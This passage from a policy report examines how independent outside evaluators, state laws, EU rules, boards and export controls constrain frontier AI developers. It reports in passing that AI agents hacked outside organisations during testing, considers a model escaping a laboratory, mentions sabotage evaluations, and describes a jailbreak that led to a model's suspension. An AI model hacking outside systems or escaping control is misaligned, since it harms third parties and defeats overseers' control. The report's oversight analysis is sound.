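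Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a more familiar conflict of interest, because Accenture also does business with Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group, for which Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in the new arrangement, and Anthropic says no settled system exists for funding outside evaluation. However much of this money pays for evaluation, Accenture could lose business if it published a finding that frightened Claude's customers.

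Accenture is a very large company, so Anthropic may account for only a small part of its income, but that may not be enough to make it independent. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from its audit client Enron, the energy company that collapsed the following year. More than half of that was for work other than the audit. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled the account. Congress later barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

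There is still a case for using commercial firms, because donations can fund only so many evaluators and a large firm can hire much faster than a nonprofit. If every frontier developer is to have outside evaluators, some evaluators will probably have to charge for the work. The developer can pay them without also choosing the evaluator or deciding whether to rehire it.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

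Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested such a separation in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing a client.

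The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. Independent technicians returned to some of the factories to repeat the measurements.
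4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also had technicians take measurements at factories under the old system to check how honest the usual reports were. Auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but the technicians found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were inventing passing figures.

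Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the most polluting ones made most of the reductions. Some audit firms worked under both systems during the same period and reported more truthfully under the new one, apparently because their incentives were better.

Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment doesn't show how much the central pool alone would have achieved. Gujarat also had advantages that AI evaluation lacks. A technician can measure the same chimney again, compare the result with an exact limit, and report it to a regulator that can punish the factory. An evaluator who judges that a model is unlikely to sabotage its developer has no comparable instrument, and another competent evaluator might disagree in good faith.

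Random assignment would be difficult for AI developers too, because few organisations can do the work. A common fund looks more practical. Each developer could pay in according to its size, and a body outside the industry could choose the evaluators and set their fees. A developer that agreed to this for several years would give up the power to choose who examines it, which Anthropic keeps under its arrangements with both METR and Accenture.

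### The case against METR, and the replies

Gyges argues that METR would fail the legal independence test for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

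Gyges also finds financial connections. Investors in Anthropic are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to nonprofits working on AI. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR emerged from the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient funded under an earlier name. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects the parties expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it.

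His other practical objection is staffing. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. He writes that even a perfectly independent METR couldn't record everything Anthropic does.

METR's published criticism is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It judged the staff survey too small and too coarse to show much about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

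METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk was very low, and when it reviewed the August report it agreed that the risk was low. Independence matters most for findings like these, because they suit the company. In the February case, METR said it relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release. This included its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research, so readers can check part of its reasoning.

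The autumn assessment involved another conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no such conflict to review that person's work. A careful firm would do roughly the same, but METR still needs people with skills that Anthropic also wants. Gyges suggests that METR go further and pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could do that without any company's permission.

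Cotra instead proposes that evaluators publish their evidence and methods, so that outside scientists can judge whether they did a good job and AI companies find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. METR couldn't do this fully at Anthropic because of the redactions. When a company lets evaluators publish less evidence, readers have to rely more on the evaluators' character and judgement. METR said that readers of its November assessment had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

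### How far the comparison with bank examiners holds

Chan and Huamani note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the idea of giving evaluators employee-like access, so Anthropic's comparison of its embedded evaluators with bank examiners may matter beyond Anthropic. Embedded evaluators and bank examiners may both work inside the companies they assess, but they have very different powers.

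| | Examiner at a large US bank | METR team at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Who pays | The regulator, often from compulsory fees on banks | Donors, with free tokens from Anthropic |
| Who reads the full findings | The regulator and the bank | METR and Anthropic |
| What the public reads | Usually very little | METR's conclusions, with redactions |
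| Who can order changes | The regulator | Anthropic |
| Who can end the arrangement | The regulator | Anthropic |

In banking, too, the industry often funds its own supervision. National banks pay nearly the whole budget of their main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes an examiner's report. This arrangement is closer to the central pool in Gujarat than to an ordinary consulting contract.

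METR publishes more of its findings than bank examiners do. US law keeps most examination reports secret, even from the bank's shareholders, but examiners can work in secret because their employer can act on what they find. METR has no such power behind it, so it depends on the public, investors and lawmakers to read its findings and respond. Redaction therefore harms METR's work more than secrecy harms a bank examiner's.

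Examiners with legal powers have sometimes still deferred to the companies they examined. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that staff were too deferential to the banks, and one staff member told him that capture had set in within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011, secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, some of which showed colleagues reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. She said it did so because she had refused to soften a finding about Goldman, but the New York Fed denied that this was the reason.

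Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) found broader evidence in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Federal and state examiners take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the researchers could compare how each rated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy, and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no evidence that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

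That last result should make critics a little more cautious about METR's job offer. The rest of the study is less favourable to METR, which has few staff and may well share Anthropic's view of what is at stake. People who want nothing from those they examine can still be too lenient because they sympathise with them.

Banking regulators have some protections that AI evaluators could copy. They move examiners from one bank to another, and US law makes some senior examiners wait a year before they join a bank they supervised. METR could adopt a waiting period now. Rotation would be harder, because METR has nowhere else to send the six people at Anthropic until other developers accept permanent teams.

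The more important change would be to give a public authority access to the unredacted findings, the kind of access bank regulators have. Granting Byrne's request for a confidential copy would do this for one report. His committee couldn't order Anthropic to change anything, but elected officials could for the first time compare METR's conclusions with the evidence that Anthropic removed.

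## What the law requires and what breaking it costs

Byrne's committee asked Anthropic for METR's evidence, and Anthropic refused. The EU's AI Office has more power to get information, because a company that doesn't properly answer its formal requests risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given the office documents about agents that hacked outside organisations in the summer of 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

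State attorneys general enforce the American state laws on frontier models, and the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Others have little role in enforcement. Someone who thinks Northlake has broken its safety framework can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over the breach.

An enforcer can also demand evidence, although the laws differ in how much a company must hand over before anyone suspects a breach. A law is also harder to escape than a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop by publishing a new page on its website. To escape a law, the company has to stop doing the covered business where the law applies, or get the law changed.

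### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share much of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put most duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to do four main things:

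- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of its release, with a summary of the risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury

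The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger or a breach. A "catastrophic" risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The summaries on internal use are confidential, and a developer may choose its own reasonable schedule for submitting them. SB 53 gives the state no right to test a model or inspect an office. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions. It must also keep the full text for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the attorney general investigates.

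SB 53 does not forbid companies from training or releasing a dangerous model. Northlake could publish an assessment showing a serious risk, release the model anyway and still comply with the law, if its own framework allowed the release.

Lawmakers had considered stricter rules. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have imposed duties before training began, including the ability to shut a model down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) lists a section on independent audits in an August 2025 draft of SB 53, but the enacted law has no such section.

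New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned the two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The main differences favour the regulator. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California, and needs the state's agreement to change the schedule for its summaries on internal use. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting rules without new legislation.

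The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) provides that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer doesn't have to show that its model is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

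New York also dropped the strictest rule in its original bill. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, that rule would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they had found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

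Illinois went further on checking. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American law to require large AI developers to have outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the governor signed it, fills several gaps that the White House accord left open:

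- The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The report must describe the auditor's methods, conflicts of interest and any material deviation from the law.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

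The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. The bill also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a business partner such as Accenture could audit Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law, which mostly means publishing what it was required to publish and following its own framework. A developer with a weak framework could therefore get an excellent audit result. The auditor sees unredacted material, but the developer sends the state only the redacted report. If Illinois officials wanted to know what was redacted, they might end up in much the same position as Byrne.

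### How a company's own promise becomes enforceable

All three states require a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose Northlake's framework promises 30 days of outside testing before each release, and Northlake releases a model after ten. Since the start of 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue for up to $1 million over such a breach, even though the law itself doesn't require 30 days of testing. If a company wrote its White House commitments into its framework, a state could enforce those too.

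A developer can escape a promise in its framework by changing the framework first. California's law, SB 53, requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. Read literally, the clause would let Northlake delete the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its justification weeks later. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic gave its reasons sooner than the law required, and the law offered no obvious way to stop the change.

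Exceptions in the framework also become part of the rule. If OpenAI used its exception for rivals' high-risk systems and met the conditions it has set, it would still be following its framework.

This arrangement gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vague, because a state can enforce a promise of 30 days of testing much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" testing. New York's version partly counters this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The new office could perhaps use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. When a developer rewrites its framework in 2027, outsiders should compare the numbers and deadlines in the old and new texts.

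California bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. This ban can apply to promises and claims outside the framework. It would be hard to apply to, for example, Anthropic's August statement about how much AI had sped up its research, which METR criticised. A court would first have to decide whether the statement concerned catastrophic risk, and the law exempts statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

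California's law could make federal guidance enforceable. The state may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on incident reporting are at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version. A developer that makes this declaration and fails to meet the federal standard breaks California's law, even if the federal document is only advice. As described in the press, the White House accord wouldn't qualify, because it has no comparable reporting rules.

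### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks such as cyberattacks, loss of control and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

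Under that second duty, a developer that fully documented a severe systemic risk but did nothing to reduce it would break EU law, whereas in California it might comply. A provider must also tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will count among the most advanced, so the law applies to some extent before release. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

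A code of practice explains in more detail how companies can meet these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the others but must show in another way that it meets them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that under Commission guidelines, companies that haven't signed can expect more requests for information.

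Signatories to the safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This promise comes closest of any in these texts to limiting development itself. It has the same weakness as the Seoul promise, because the company defines what is acceptable and makes the first judgement, but here the Commission can question that judgement and demand the evidence. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions that include companies that have looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one.

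The Commission has been able to enforce all this since 2 August 2026. It can first demand documents, then access to the model for an evaluation (including its source code), and then corrective measures, which in serious cases can include taking a model off the market. If a provider under scrutiny offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission may also make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies to end an investigation.

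The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. Companies may share more in an informal conversation than in a legal dispute, but outsiders can't see what the office asked for in these talks or what it accepted.

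### China's check before release

Chinese measures in force since August 2023 require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the mainland public a generative AI service that could shape public opinion. Officials can therefore delay a launch by not accepting the filing.

Much of the assessment concerns what the model may say. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination and breaches of privacy. In one test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, so a model could pass even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

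The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so this check does not cover training or internal deployment. A filing does not show that a company would accept an outside veto by choice. Z.ai was among the first companies to open a chatbot under these rules, but it had no other lawful way to reach the Chinese public.

| | What the public can read | What the government receives | Outside audit | Limit on development itself |
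| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | Framework and model reports | Incident reports and summaries on internal use | No | None |
| New York | Framework and model reports | The same, plus a disclosure statement | No | Registration only |
| Illinois | The same, plus a redacted audit report | The same, plus the redacted audit report | Every year from 2028 | Registration only |
| EU | Summary of training content | Notice of the most advanced models; documents and model access on demand | The Commission can order an evaluation | A duty to reduce systemic risks |
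| China | Official lists of services that have filed | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Officials can run their own tests | None before public release |

### When a fine changes the decision

A company that cared only about money would obey a rule when breaking it cost more than it gained:

p × F + L > G

Here p is the chance that the enforcer detects the breach and wins the case, F is the fine, L is the company's other expected losses (customers, staff, legal costs, reputation) and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

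The American fines are small. A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's ceiling grows with the company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives it as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Treating a euro as a dollar to keep the sums simple:

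| Annual revenue | Largest first fine in California | As a share of revenue | Largest EU fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 million | $1 million | 0.2% | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $1 million | 0.01% | $300 million |
| $300 billion | $1 million | 0.0003% | $9 billion |

The last row is roughly the size of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which earns $1 million in under two minutes.

Suppose Northlake has revenue of $2 billion. Its framework requires a risk assessment that would delay a launch by two weeks, and launching without it would bring in an extra $20 million. In California, the fine would be only $1 million even if Northlake were certain to be caught, so the other $19 million needed to offset the gain would have to come from L. In the EU, the maximum fine would be $60 million, so a chance of more than one in three of paying it would outweigh the gain without L. If the chance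 were only 10%, the expected fine would be $6 million, and the remaining $14 million would have to come from L.

These are maximum fines, and a regulator might well impose much less for a first offence. If the Commission fined Northlake a tenth of the maximum, the fine alone wouldn't deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The state fines, however, apply to each violation. Northlake would need to commit 20 violations in California before the fines matched its gain, or eight in New York, where the fine for each violation after the first can reach $3 million. It is unclear how many violations a court would count in a single rushed launch.

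The civil penalties in all three states also exclude frontier developers below the revenue threshold, even though these developers have some duties, such as reporting incidents. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue could fail to report an incident without risking these fines.

The chance of detecting a violation is probably low too, at least for anything that happens inside a company. California depends mostly on what developers report and on whistleblowers. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Illinois's audits should raise the chance of detection, which may matter more than the size of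 its fines.

The formula leaves out the many managers who obey laws without calculating anything. A company's lawyers will usually advise against a deliberate breach even when the fine is trivial, and directors don't want to explain one to investors or to a government customer. So the state laws may well work better than the formula suggests. But they would then work through L, which depends on people finding out about a breach and caring, much as it does for a voluntary promise. The law still helps, because a court's finding is harder to dismiss than a critic's accusation.

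### Enforcement so far

An early dispute over California's law concerned the wording of a company's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project can't ask a court to settle the question, because only the attorney general can sue.

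In the spring of 2026, before the European Commission's enforcement powers began, OpenAI gave it access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission had no such access to Anthropic's Mythos, and a spokesman said it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began in August. Anthropic did offer the EU's cybersecurity agency access, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. What the companies gave in the spring is better evidence of willingness than anything they have handed over since, because they could not be fined for refusing then.

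The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about systemic risk. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the office didn't send requests to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore have been unusually open.

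By October the questions had turned to the summer's hacks, in which models had got into outside systems during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A request for information is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach of the law.

The case may depend on how the Act defines a general-purpose model. The definition, which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. If they are right, a developer could lose control of an unreleased model in its own laboratory without breaking these rules, however much damage the model did elsewhere.

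The Commission could counter that the Act must cover some activity before release, since companies have to notify it of the most advanced models while still developing them. And if the model involved was already on sale when it escaped, the exemption wouldn't apply. But the lawyers' reading fits the Act's wording well, and a model that a company only ever used internally would be the hardest case for the Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic could each answer the questions without conceding the legal point, so whether they answer fully or rely on the exemption will be a useful indicator of their willingness to accept outside monitoring.

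xAI's owner faces a separate EU case. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It did so under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, so the case concerns harmful content on X and not how xAI trains or tests its models.

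### Is the law too slow, or does it fix the wrong tests?

The law is slow here. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission's powers over model providers did not begin until two years later. Enforcement can then take another two years. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in that time.

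Auditors are due under the voluntary accord a year before the Illinois audits begin. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the later start in Illinois gives people time to build the auditing expertise the law will need. The Illinois auditor will also have the right to see unredacted material, and the developer can't end the arrangement after a bad year without breaking the law. The accord and the law could work together if companies use 2027 to learn what a good audit involves.

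Laws can also change behaviour before anyone pays a fine. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once the Commission began asking questions and publishing preliminary findings, none of which led to a fine in the first year.

The American laws specify hardly any tests, so the complaint that the law requires the wrong ones mostly doesn't apply to them. They let each developer choose its tests and thresholds, and they require a review of the framework every year. This keeps the rules from becoming outdated, but it also lets each company choose easy tests.

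Models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations aren't "frontier models" under any of the three state laws, so a developer needn't publish the required report when it releases one. That threshold already looks wrong. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier. (Lawyers might count differently from engineers, because the laws include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.) The EU set its threshold for systemic risk ten times lower, at 10^25, and the Commission can add models trained with less compute if it considers them just as capable.

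California's lawmakers expected the number in their definition to become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition. The legislature would then have to pass any change.

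## Who can delay or stop a model

The most direct test of whether a developer is constrained is to see if its work stops when someone outside management says no. A company that faces a fine can pay it and go ahead, but it can't do that if an outsider has the power to stop the work.

That depends on which work. A developer makes at least five decisions about a model that someone else could block.

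| Decision | Who outside management could block it | On what basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting a training run | The board; European privacy regulators, for personal data | Company law; data protection law |
| Continuing a training run | The same | The same |
| Internal deployment | The board; the US government, for staff who are foreign nationals | Company law; export controls |
| Release | The board; OpenAI's safety and security committee; China's internet regulator; the US government, for foreign users | Company law; terms agreed with two attorneys general; Chinese filing rules; export controls |
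| Continued availability | The board; the European Commission, within the EU; the US government, for foreign users; European privacy regulators | Company law; the AI Act; export controls; data protection law |

Boards appear in every row because company law lets directors overrule executives. How much that is worth depends on who can replace the directors.

### Boards and the people who choose them

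According to Mascellino, the board committees promised under the White House accord are to ensure that the companies fix reported problems. A determined committee could read that as permission to delay a release until the problems are fixed, but only if its members were not removed.

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the chief executive and also holds about 60% of the shareholder votes. If independent directors told him to delay a model, he could replace them at the next annual meeting. Elon Musk has long had majority voting control of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is a little different. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes and neither is chief executive, so a committee with their support could overrule Sundar Pichai. (Brin has worked on Google's AI models himself, so he may not be a detached judge.)

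OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over the company to people who are not there to represent shareholders.

OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change. They settled on terms in October 2025, and several concern the safety and security committee:

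- The committee belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

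This is the strongest power to stop a model inside any of these companies, at least on paper. OpenAI can't drop it just by changing a policy on its website, because the attorneys general could go to court to enforce it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI is willing to be limited, since the company accepted the terms to get a restructuring it badly wanted.

The terms explicitly let the committee halt only a model's release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, and its power to require safeguards might extend to a training run or internal use, but OpenAI could dispute that. The committee's independence is also weak, because the foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members when the terms took effect. The exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

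Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever stopped anything. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, saying that its proceedings were confidential. Duball relays a later, discouraging New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents hacked Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing. It isn't clear from Duball's account whether the concerns reached the committee.

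A formal power can also fail when directors use it, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A committee that halted an important release might face the same pressure from employees if the value of their shares depended on that release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block a model itself. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and it holds a special class of shares that mainly lets it elect directors, eventually a majority of the board. To stop a model, the trust would have to choose directors who were prepared to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, and by then the model might have been on sale for months.

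Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards. They had to share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they didn't need approval. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. This makes sense as a safeguard against incompetent trustees, but it also means investors could remove the check if it became expensive. There is no public case of the trust stopping or delaying a model.

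### What governments can order

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It has had this power only since August 2026 and has not publicly used it. An order would cover the EU market, so a company could comply and still sell the model elsewhere. Article 93 doesn't mention training runs.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. He had earlier postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead. The framework that followed in August is also voluntary.

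Yet in June, two months before that framework, the US government had used export controls to stop a frontier model.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later, the US government issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States. The directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

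The letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one model that shared the weakness. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the action disproportionate.

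The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, a program that screens what passes between the user and the model. The classifier blocked the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

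The government stopped a model that was already on sale, apparently because of a flaw that someone had found, and the model changed before it returned. Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to showing every step from an outside finding to a setback for the company.

Anthropic's compliance is weak evidence of its willingness to accept such limits, though, because the law required it to obey the order, which it thought was wrong. It had accepted testing voluntarily. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards alongside Anthropic's own teams, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities, and the launch went ahead. Three days later, the compulsory order imposed a limit that the voluntary testers had no power to impose.

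The order also limited who could use a model inside Anthropic, because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country as an export. American staff could presumably have kept using it. Even so, this is a rare example of an outsider limiting internal deployment, though that seems to have been a side effect of the order.

### Other times when an outsider said no

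Privacy regulators have a longer record of stopping AI products than safety bodies do, and it covers more companies:

- **OpenAI.** In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, until it had added age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.
- **Google.** It put off the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish Data Protection Commission said it had not received the information it needed. Bard arrived about a month later.
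- **Meta.** In June 2024 it paused a plan to train its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts, at the Irish regulator's request. It started almost a year later.
- **X.** In August 2024 the Irish regulator took the platform to court in Dublin, and X agreed to suspend the use of certain posts by Europeans to train xAI's chatbot Grok.

The last two cases limited training itself, which no AI safety body is known to have done. But the regulators were protecting personal data and had no reason to ask whether the models were dangerous. Meta and xAI could also keep training on all other data. The cases mainly show that large developers stop when a regulator with clear legal power tells them to, and often fix the problem fairly quickly.

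Safety testers have mostly prompted changes to models without delaying them. For example, developers fixed flaws that the UK institute and CAISI had found. There is no well-documented case of a developer cancelling a model or stopping a training run because an evaluator advised it to. Unreported cases may exist, since a company that dropped a model after a bad private report would have little reason to announce it, and the evaluator might not be allowed to.

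### Limits that companies chose themselves

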